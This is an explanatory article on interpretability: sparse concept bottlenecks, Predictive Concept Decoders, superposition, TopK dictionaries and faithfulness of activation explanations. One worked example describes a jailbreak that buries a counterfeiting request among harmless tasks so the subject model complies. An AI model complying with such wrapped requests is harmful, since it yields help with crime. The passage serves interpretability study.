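# Sparse concept bottlenecks between model activations and natural-language explanations: design choices and faithfulness

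## What is a sparse concept bottleneck, and why place one before an explanation?

A sparse concept bottleneck is a filter between a language model's internal numbers and a second model that explains those numbers in words. The filter scores each internal state against a fixed dictionary of concepts and passes on only the few concepts with the highest scores, so the explainer has to work from a short list. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, build such filters because an explanation can be fluent but false, and readers have few ways to notice. For example, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an explainer trained with such a filter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

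### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this vector has 4,096 entries. The activation carries much of what the model has computed about the text so far, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the raw numbers as opaque to a human reader. The subject model is the model whose activations someone wants to explain.

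The obvious way to read an activation is one entry at a time, in the hope that one number tracks French text and another tracks dogs. This mostly fails. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models, and that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They trace this to superposition: a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions if each property gets a direction in the space instead of a neuron of its own. If property $i$ is present with strength $f_i$ and has direction $w_i$, the activation is the sum

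$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i .$$

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Properties stored along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere, because a property that is present also looks like a faint trace of every property whose direction overlaps with its own. Interference is low when most properties are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

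*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two on-or-off properties are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only one property is on, the sign of $h$ shows which. If both are on, they cancel and $h$ is zero, just as when both are off. If each is on independently with probability $p$, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each property's variance, which is about 99% when $p$ is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the properties are. A linear test can therefore give a weak result for a property that is stored almost perfectly.

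Neurons can be hard to read even without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two properties with perpendicular directions still produce polysemantic neurons if those directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and there is no reason to expect its axes to mean anything. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately) describe its computation about as sparsely as learned directions do. Around a hundred of these neurons were enough to control behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. This weakens the claim that neurons must be replaced with other units, but it doesn't show which units are easier for a person to read.

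### Dictionaries and the TopK rule

If properties lie along directions, we can search for those directions. A dictionary is a set of $m$ such directions, where $m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in the activation. Each direction is a concept (often called a "feature" or "latent" in the literature), and a concept's score is how strongly a given activation points along it.

The standard way to learn a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few concepts. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an activation $x$ goes through two steps:

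$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per concept, so $z$ is a list of $m$ scores, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per concept and adds those columns up in proportion to the scores, which gives the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

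$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero.

That penalty is a clumsy tool. It controls the number of active concepts only indirectly, through a weight $\lambda$ that someone has to tune, and it shrinks every positive score, including those that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a hard rule:

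$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the designer now picks the length of the list. At equal sparsity, it also gave better reconstructions than the baseline, and Gao and colleagues used it to train a dictionary of 16 million concepts on GPT-4 activations.

A sparse concept bottleneck uses the same rule but does something else with the result. Its encoder turns an activation into a short list of active concepts, and its decoder is a language model that reads the list and answers questions in words. (The rebuilding half of an SAE also goes by the name "decoder", which causes some confusion.)

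An SAE's training does not reward readability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) stresses that the loss would be just as low if no person could understand any of the SAE's directions. Concepts are named after training, when a person or a model looks at the passages where a concept scores highest and writes down what they have in common.

### A worked example

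For example, an activation might have three entries, $(2,\ 1.5,\ 0)$, and a dictionary might have five concepts. The first concept is labeled "money", the second "law", and the fourth, whose direction lies between the directions of those two, "contracts". If we ignore the offsets, each concept's score is the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction. The fourth concept's score is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 2.4$.

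| Concept | Direction | Score | Kept at $k=2$? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ("money") | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | yes |
| 2 ("law") | (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | no |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | no |
| 4 ("contracts") | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.4 | yes |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.9 | no |

TopK keeps "contracts, 2.4; money, 2" and drops "law", even though "law" scored high and "money" and "law" together would have rebuilt the activation exactly, as $2 \times (1,0,0) + 1.5 \times (0,1,0)$. TopK ranks each concept by its own score and ignores how much the concepts it selects overlap. "Contracts" comes first because its direction is close to that of the whole activation.

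So a concept's absence from the list is weak evidence that the activation lacks it. The remaining numbers also carry information beyond the concepts they are labeled with, a small case of what researchers call leakage. Anyone who knows the directions can solve $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8y = 2.4$ to find $y = 1.5$, the score of the concept that the filter dropped.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

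A verbaliser is any model that turns the activations of another model, the subject model, into text. The usual method inserts the subject model's activation into the verbaliser's own processing, next to a question in ordinary words, and the verbaliser writes an answer. But the verbaliser is also a language model, so it can draw on its own knowledge when it answers. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, illustrate this with a question about which country a person named Alice comes from. The answer would read the same whether the verbaliser found the country in the subject model's activations or found only the input text there and supplied the country from what it already knows about Alice.

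*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies two terms for this problem. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be either without being the other. The paper's example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness is a text generator trained on human-written explanations, and a verbaliser is similar enough to raise the same concern. The paper also describes a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the reasons, and suggests that this may be the worst case.

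Asking people to rate explanations therefore doesn't test faithfulness, since raters who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations are useful doesn't test it either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because nicer-looking highlights go with correct outputs, but they would learn nothing true about the model's reasoning. Milder versions of this problem occur in real research. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both looked valid.

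"Faithful" covers two claims, and much of the disagreement about verbalisers comes from mixing them. An explanation can be true of what the subject model *represents* (the activation encodes contracts) or of what *drives its behaviour* (the model gave this answer because of that encoding). *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) is unusually explicit about using the word only for claims about the activation, not about the model's later computation.

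Šekrst and Geld want evidence that a concept influenced the model's answer, and their standard for such evidence is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a concept for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed that concept and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Finding "Texas" in the activation would not by itself have shown that the answer depended on it.

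*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that the information that can be decoded from a model's activations can differ from the information the model uses. It studies vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations for others no longer affects the prediction. In the middle layers, the same swap flips the prediction, even though probes find little about the count there. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a similar problem affects SAEs, because a direction can help reconstruct an activation without playing any causal role.

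Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, a decoder can extract a little information about a property from the activation. Near the top, intervening on the property changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and at the top level the account predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. By itself, a list of active concepts is evidence for claims at the lower levels.

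### From concept bottleneck models to bottlenecked explainers

The word "bottleneck" comes from an older design in which the causal claim follows almost directly from the architecture. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers of the form $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The first part, $g$, predicts a set of concepts from the image $x$, and people choose and name these concepts in advance. The second part, $f$, predicts the target using only those concepts.

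The knee x-ray model used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict a grade of arthritis. The bird model used 112 concepts, such as wing colour, to identify which of 200 species a photograph showed. The constraint did not hurt performance much. The jointly trained version had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network on x-rays (0.418 against 0.441), but misclassified more of the bird photographs (19.9% against 17.5%).

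In return, people can edit the concepts. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one value, and the predicted grade changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues note that this works only if the prediction depends on the image solely through the concepts. Such edits have no effect in a network that predicts concepts as a side task. If a network receives both the concepts and the raw image, information can bypass the concepts, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single one. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) restates the principle and describes later variants that generate the concept set with a language model, so people don't have to annotate every image.

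A sparse concept bottleneck for explanations uses a similar design for a different purpose. Huang and colleagues note that a concept bottleneck model is meant to stand alone, whereas they aim to understand a separate subject model. That model is already trained, and attaching a bottleneck doesn't change how it computes its outputs. Editing "bone spur" in Koh's classifier changes the diagnosis, but editing "contracts" in the list changes only what the explainer writes, not what the subject model does. The guarantee that the output depends on the concepts therefore applies to the explanation, not to the subject model's output. The concepts are also unnamed directions learned in training.

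A bottleneck is placed before an explanation to restrict what the explainer can use. If the list of concepts is the only path from the activation to the explainer, any information the explainer has about that particular activation must come through the list. Huang and colleagues enforce this by never showing the decoder the original activation. They also withhold the question from the encoder so that it cannot tailor the list to one answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the effect as forcing answers to be "mechanistically grounded", which is right if it means grounded in the list. The explainer can still add details from its general knowledge. For example, a language model given "contracts" and "money" can easily invent a divorce settlement in Ohio.

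The list is short enough for a person to inspect. Huang and colleagues pass on 16 concepts per token from a dictionary of 32,768, and a person can read 16 labels far more easily than 4,096 numbers. The forum post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published to accompany their paper, gives this as the main reason for wanting sparsity and treats whether sparse concepts solve superposition as beside the point. However, the limit applies to each token, so a 16-token passage can produce up to 256 entries, and each entry is only as informative as its label.

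Because of these two steps, a reader can check each answer against a list of concepts. If the explainer writes that the text concerns a financial agreement, "contracts" and "money" on the list support the claim. Nothing on the list supports the divorce or Ohio, so the reader can mark them as likely confabulation. Without a bottleneck, the reader would have to compare the explainer's sentence with the raw activation. A free-text bottleneck is itself a written description, so its words are the claims that need checking. The check does not show why the subject model produced its output. To find out whether the model *acted* on "contracts", someone would have to change that concept inside it and observe the output, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas.

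## How does a Predictive Concept Decoder turn activations into answers?

A Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD) has an encoder, which reduces each activation to 16 active concepts, and a decoder, which answers questions using those concepts. Huang and colleagues first trained the two together to predict what came next in ordinary web text, then trained the decoder alone to answer questions. The subject model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

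### The encoder and the decoder

The encoder treats every token separately. For an activation $a$, it computes

$$\mathcal{E}(a) = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}) .$$

As in a TopK SAE, $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per concept and gives 32,768 scores, and TopK keeps the 16 largest. $W_{\text{emb}}$ has one column per concept, and the columns for those 16 concepts are multiplied by their scores and added to give a single vector the same size as the activation.

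A column of $W_{\text{emb}}$ can be any vector that helps the decoder, because a PCD's training doesn't require $\mathcal{E}(a)$ to resemble $a$. An SAE's second matrix, by contrast, has to reconstruct the activation. In a PCD, a concept's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active, and its column in $W_{\text{emb}}$ determines what the decoder receives. A label written from passages where the concept is active therefore describes only the row.

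A person inspecting the bottleneck can see 16 separate concepts with their scores, but the decoder receives only their weighted sum and must extract the information it needs from that.

The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, built a similar reader without a bottleneck, and they chose a copy because they had earlier found that models have privileged access to their own representations. Training then changes the copy through a low-rank adapter, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a small learned correction:

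$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA .$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. At $r = 16$, the rank that Choi and colleagues used, correcting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Huang and colleagues varied the rank and saw no clear effect on how interpretable the concepts became.

The system passes the encoder's output to the decoder as soft tokens. A language model normally looks up a vector for each input token in a fixed table. At a soft token, the system skips the lookup and inserts its own vector, here $\mathcal{E}(a)$. Choi and colleagues use a row of question marks as placeholders for these vectors, one per activation, and put the question after them as ordinary text.

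The technique comes from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*. After trying different layers, they chose to read from layer 15 of the subject model and write to layer 0 of the decoder. They reason that the middle layers hold the richest representations of meaning, and that starting at layer 0 gives the decoder as many steps as possible to process the activation. A layer-15 activation differs from the vectors layer 0 normally handles, and Pan and colleagues describe earlier methods that inserted activations into an untrained copy as often brittle. Training lets the decoder adjust to this mismatch, and in a PCD, $W_{\text{emb}}$ can also help reduce it.

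### Why the two parts have different inputs

The encoder doesn't receive the question. If it did, it could learn to activate one concept for "yes" and another for "no", and the decoder would only have to repeat the answer. Someone checking the answer against the list of active concepts would find only the answer repeated, not evidence for it. Huang and colleagues argue that the concepts must be general enough to serve many questions, because the encoder has to produce the same list whatever the question is.

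The decoder does not receive the raw activations or the text of the prompt. With either, it could answer without using the concepts, the bypass that Koh and colleagues warned about in concept bottleneck models.

These restrictions apply when the system runs. During pretraining, however, the error signal from the decoder's predictions flows back through the soft tokens into the encoder, so the decoder shapes which concepts the encoder learns.

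### Pretraining on web text

Each training example is a passage of 48 tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, cut into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. The subject model reads the prefix and the middle. The encoder takes the layer-15 activations at the 16 middle tokens and turns each into a soft token, and the decoder uses these to predict the suffix. If $s^{(t)}$ is the suffix token at position $t$, the loss is

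$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next-token}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p_{\mathcal{D}}\!\left(s^{(t)} \mid s^{(1:t-1)},\ \mathcal{E}(a^{(1:16)})\right) .$$

At each position, the decoder's penalty is larger when it assigns the correct token a lower probability. The decoder can use the earlier suffix tokens and the encoded middle, but not the text of the prefix or the middle.

For example, the prefix might introduce a recipe for bread, the middle might say "leave it somewhere warm for an hour", and the suffix might begin "until it has doubled in size". The middle doesn't mention dough, but when the subject model processes the word "it" there, attention brings in information from the prefix, so the activation at that token can represent dough. If the encoder passes on a concept for dough or baking, the decoder has a good chance of predicting "doubled". If it passes on only "warm" and "hour", the decoder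 might guess that the passage is about something else.

Huang and colleagues also begin every passage with a fixed header that contains a system message and the marker that opens a user's turn. The subject model therefore processes web text as if a user had typed it, which is close to how people later use the PCD.

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Subject model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Layer read, layer written | 15, 0 |
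| Concepts in the dictionary | 32,768 (eight per activation dimension) |
| Active concepts per token | 16 |
| Pretraining data | 9 to 144 million tokens |
| Learning rate, batch size | $10^{-4}$, 128 |
| Adapter scale $\alpha$, dropout | 32, 0.05 |

This stage needs no labeled data because the correct answer is the text that comes next. Pan and colleagues instead had a stronger language model write their 16,732 training examples.

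The suffix is only a proxy for the subject model's behaviour, because a person wrote it and the model may have continued the passage differently. The argument for training the decoder to predict it is that language models learn to predict this kind of text, so the subject model's activations at the middle tokens should contain the information it would use to continue the passage. A decoder that predicts the suffix well from those activations has extracted some of that information. The first few suffix tokens are probably the most informative, since after that the decoder can rely more on the suffix itself.

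A more direct objective would ask the decoder to match the subject model's own predictions. Huang and colleagues tried this with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{16} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_{\mathcal{S}}^{(t)} \,\Vert\, p_{\mathcal{D}}^{(t)}\right) ,$$

where $p_{\mathcal{S}}^{(t)}$ and $p_{\mathcal{D}}^{(t)}$ are the probabilities that the subject model and the decoder assign to every possible token at position $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. They expected an improvement, but the interpretability of the concepts stopped rising earlier than with the simpler loss.

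Another option is to train on text that the subject model wrote. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Activation Oracles, which answer questions about raw activations with no bottleneck. It made three other changes at the same time, and all four together improved capability only marginally. This is mild evidence that training on web text does not hurt a PCD's performance much, though nobody has run the same comparison on a PCD.

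### Dead concepts

A dictionary trained with TopK tends to lose some of its concepts. For each activation, TopK passes the error signal only to the 16 concepts it selects, one in every 2,048. A concept that is never among the top 16 gets no signal from the prediction loss to bring it back into use, and is called dead. Huang and colleagues found that nearly a third of their dictionary, roughly 10,000 concepts, had died after 72 million tokens of pretraining.

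Concepts also die in SAEs. Gao and colleagues, who count a concept as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens, found that up to 90% died without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in their 16-million-concept dictionary by initializing the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix and adding an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead concepts to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

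This second change would add a lot of compute to PCD training. In an SAE, the part that the live concepts missed is a vector that the training code gets by subtraction. In a PCD, the error appears only in the decoder's predictions, so testing what the dead concepts could contribute would require running the decoder again. Huang and colleagues didn't try it because it would have doubled the number of forward and backward passes through the decoder.

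Their own auxiliary loss works on the encoder's scores alone. Up to details of normalisation, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\epsilon_{\text{aux}}}{k_{\text{aux}}} \sum_{i \in D(a)} W_{\text{enc},i} \cdot a ,$$

where $D(a)$ contains the $k_{\text{aux}} = 500$ dead concepts that score highest on the activation $a$, and $\epsilon_{\text{aux}} = 10^{-4}$ keeps the term small. The minus sign means that training lowers the loss by raising those scores. Each step moves the directions of these dead concepts slightly towards $a$. A dead concept therefore drifts towards the activations it already matches best until it enters the top 16 for some of them. From then on it affects the decoder's predictions, and the main loss can shape it. With this term, more than 90% of the concepts stayed active, and the exact values of the two constants made little difference.

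Huang and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies, but neither worked. The first rescaled all concept directions to the same length before TopK, in case some were being selected only because they were long. The second, annealing, starts training with many active concepts and gradually reduces the number to $k$ over the first 10% of steps. This schedule comes from *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and reports that annealing improved convergence. Those SAEs rarely had problems with dead concepts, even without an auxiliary loss.

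Other recent work on dictionaries is less encouraging. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a TopK dictionary of 131,072 concepts on layer 16 of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With roughly 128 concepts active per token, about 80% of the dictionary was dead. A different training method reduced that to 39%. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, found that dead concepts increased at around 15 active concepts per input, close to a PCD's 16, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of these concepts were still active occasionally, but too rarely to be counted as alive. The number of dead concepts evidently depends a lot on the training recipe, so the result for PCDs may not carry over to a larger dictionary.

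A concept can stay active without being useful. The TopK dictionary in *Feature Starvation* concentrated its activity in a small set of nearly identical directions, and counting live concepts would not reveal this duplication. However, Huang and colleagues report that many of the concepts that died were hard to interpret, and that frequently active ones tended to have better auto-interp scores.

### Finetuning on questions about the user

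After pretraining, the decoder can continue a passage from its concepts, but it has not learned to answer questions about them. Huang and colleagues teach it to do so by finetuning it on SynthSys, a dataset that Choi and colleagues built to study what a model assumes about its user. The dataset covers 80 attributes, such as age group, each with 3 to 20 possible values.

In one example, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. A good reply depends on how much the person exercises, so it can reveal what the model has assumed. Choi and colleagues call this assumption a revealed belief. To measure it, they sample two replies and have another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge which value of the attribute (here, exercise frequency) each reply assumes. They keep the example only if the intended value is the most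 likely one and is more likely than it would be without the system prompt. The second condition is needed because models have default assumptions. If a model assumes that everyone lives in the United States, a reply suited to an American is little evidence that the prompt had an effect.

About one in five of the original examples remained for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 78,964 in total. Two stronger models then checked these examples again and wrote about 490,000 questions with answers, some open-ended and some multiple choice. In the exercise example, one question might be how active the assistant thinks the user is, with the target answer that the user exercises a few times a month.

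The decoder receives activations only from the user's message. If it also received activations from the system prompt, it could learn to read off the phrase about exercising a few times each month, and finetuning would teach it to copy text. Any information about exercise at the tokens of the calorie question must be there because the subject model carried it forward from the system prompt.

The encoder stays frozen during this stage. SynthSys questions cover a narrow range of topics, and if the encoder could still change, training would push it to use its 16 places for users' ages and habits. Adapting the encoder to the likely questions in this way would undo much of the benefit of hiding the question from it. Freezing also keeps the labels attached after pretraining valid, because each concept remains active on the same inputs. However, finetuning cannot add a concept that pretraining missed,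 so the decoder can only learn to make better use of the existing ones.

### One question from prompt to answer

Huang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for an inspirational platitude, a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, and an essay on flowers whose second sentence must be about how to print fake money. Attackers surround a harmful request with harmless material like this to get a model to answer when it would normally refuse, and in this example the model complies.

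The subject model processes the message of roughly 50 tokens, and the system saves the layer-15 activation at each token. The encoder scores each activation against all 32,768 concepts and keeps 16, giving up to 800 entries for the whole message, many of which may repeat from one token to the next. For each token, $W_{\text{emb}}$ combines the 16 concepts into one vector. The decoder receives these roughly 50 vectors as soft tokens, followed by a plain-text question asking for one surprising thing the assistant is thinking about, to be answered in a single short sentence. It then generates its answer, "How to print fake money," one token at a time.

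The decoder had no access to the essay, because the activations come from before the subject model began to reply. It also had no access to the user's words. However, the user's message contains the words "print fake money", so concepts that respond to those words could be enough to produce this answer. Readers can check the answer against the labels of the concepts active at those tokens.

The question is also well outside the finetuning data, which was about users rather than surprising thoughts. The decoder can try to answer it because it started as a general language model that could already follow instructions.

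### Concepts that are legible to the decoder

Huang and colleagues interpret the encoder in terms of an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalized this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Both therefore do best when the robot learns what the human wants and the human teaches it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the idea to an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many for an assistant to prepare for one by one.

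In a PCD, the encoder plays the assistant and the decoder plays the human. Both are trained to improve the decoder's predictions, so training favours concepts that the decoder can use. The question corresponds to the human's private goal because only the decoder receives it. Huang and colleagues point out that if the decoder were a person, the concepts would have to be legible to people. They are instead legible to a language model, which the paper calls a "(very rough) proxy" for a person.

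Concepts that the decoder can interpret are more likely to be understandable to people, but this isn't guaranteed, and researchers have to test it separately. The decoder trains alongside the encoder on millions of tokens, so it can learn whatever conventions the encoder happens to use. Their shared training objective doesn't reward them for using conventions that people can follow. A human reader gets no such training and has only the concept labels.

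*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests rewarding an assistant for how well a human performs with its help, with another language model standing in for the human during training. This objective would be closer to the real goal, provided the stand-in doesn't also adapt to the encoder's private conventions.

Under the assistance-game view, Huang and colleagues value linear directions as a compressed summary that people can inspect and the decoder can elaborate on. They don't claim that these directions are the true structure of the subject model's representations.

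### Proposed extensions

If legibility is what matters, the encoder doesn't have to be a single matrix, and the bottleneck doesn't have to be an unordered set. A set containing "Alice", "Bob" and "debt" fits both "Alice owes Bob money" and "Bob owes Alice money", so it doesn't show who owes whom. Huang and colleagues propose, but haven't built, bottlenecks that also express relations between concepts. Their forum post mentions propositional formulas as one possible form.

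Another proposed change is to replace the linear encoder with a transformer that reads across several tokens. This could capture facts that are not clear from any single activation, but it would weaken an advantage of the current design. A linear encoder can do very little reasoning, so if it activates "debt", the activation must already point in roughly that direction. A transformer could infer the debt from separate clues that the subject model never combined. The list of active concepts would then include some that the encoder inferred itself, and a reader could not easily tell which ones.

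Reading from several layers is the extension with the most evidence, although that evidence comes from decoders without a bottleneck. Choi and colleagues compared a decoder that reads only layer 15 with one that reads every layer. The all-layer decoder was much better for steering, which was done by optimising the subject model's activations against the decoder's answers, but neither was clearly better at reading user attributes. For Activation Oracles, *Reading Between the Layers* reports gains of up to 7% with three layers and up to 11% with six, on classification tasks unlike those in training. The forum version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that the best single layer was 62% of the way through the model, and that five neighbouring layers did somewhat better. Layer 15 of Llama's 32 is a little under halfway, so a PCD might improve just by reading a later layer.

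Adding layers is harder with a bottleneck than with these other methods. Taking 16 concepts from each of five layers would give a person 80 to check per token, while keeping the total at 16 would leave about three per layer.

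## What should the concepts be trained to do?

A PCD and a TopK SAE have encoders of the same form, but they learn different dictionaries because their training objectives differ. Researchers have trained such encoders to reconstruct the activation, preserve the subject model's output, or help a decoder predict later text. Different objectives may work best for human readers and for the decoder.

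### Three objectives

A standard SAE minimises the reconstruction error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2$, where $\hat{a}$ is the reconstructed activation. This loss penalises errors of a given size equally in every direction, so directions along which activations vary a lot dominate it, whether or not the subject model's later layers use them.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed judging the rebuilt activation by its effect on the output instead. The subject model runs once as usual and once with $\hat{a}$ in place of $a$, and training minimises the difference between its two sets of predictions:

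$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p^{(t)} \,\Vert\, \hat{p}^{(t)}\right) .$$

Here $p^{(t)}$ and $\hat{p}^{(t)}$ are the next-token probabilities at position $t$ with the original and the rebuilt activation. The subject model's weights stay fixed. (The KL loss in the previous section instead trained a separate decoder to match the subject model's predictions.)

For a small error $\delta = \hat{a} - a$ at one token, this loss is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$, where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in each direction. An error in a direction that later layers don't use adds nothing to the loss. For example, an activation might have one part with variance 100 that no later layer uses, and another with variance 1 that determines whether the next token is "yes" or "no". If the dictionary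 has room for only one concept, training with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ keeps the first part, because dropping it would add 100 to the loss instead of 1, while training with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ keeps the second, because only that part affects the output.

The PCD's objective is the next-token loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next-token}}$ from the previous section. It rewards information about the coming text that the decoder can't infer from the suffix so far or from its general knowledge of language. It doesn't reward information that doesn't help predict the next 16 tokens, such as a fact that the subject model will need three paragraphs later. It also bypasses the subject model's later layers, so it can reward a concept for information that the activation contains but the subject model never uses. Of the three objectives, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the closest to faithfulness about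 behaviour, because only it tests concepts through the subject model's own computation.

### The same output by a different route

Even training with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ doesn't guarantee that the subject model computes its output in the usual way. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and compared three that damaged its predictions by similar amounts. The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss, normally 3.139, rose when it ran on activations rebuilt by each SAE.

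| Training objective | Active concepts per token | Live concepts | Rise in prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-trained SAE needed fewer than half as many active concepts as the standard one. Its training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the standard SAE twice the data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably close the gap. Much of what a standard SAE stores evidently matters little for the model's next prediction.

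However, the output-trained SAE changed the activations at every later layer much more than the standard SAE did, so the model was probably producing similar predictions by different computations. Retraining with a different random seed also produced quite different concepts. Many sets of concepts can apparently preserve the output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ does not favor the set that the model normally uses.

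To address this, Braun and colleagues added a penalty for changing the activations at later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{later}} = \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ here counts layers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This version, the last row of the table, kept most of the savings in active concepts. It disturbed the later layers about as little as a standard SAE and found similar concepts from one seed to the next. Its auto-interp scores were at least as good as the standard SAE's.

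The same problem could be worse in a PCD, because its decoder adapts during training, whereas GPT-2's later layers stayed fixed. Training several PCDs with different seeds and comparing their dictionaries would show how arbitrary the choice of concepts is.

### A comparison on equal data

Huang and colleagues compared the objectives on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same web text for every encoder. They measured the average auto-interp score of 400 random concepts. They also measured coverage, which is how accurately the best single concept could separate users with a given value of a SynthSys user attribute from users without it.

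With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the PCD with 16 active concepts did better than SAEs with either 16 or 50. With more data, the SAE with 50 overtook it, largely because the PCD levelled off. Increasing the PCD's number of active concepts brought slight gains at best. With 16 active concepts each, the PCD and the SAE improved with data at a comparable rate. The result therefore favours SAEs only if a reader can accept three times as many labels to check per token.

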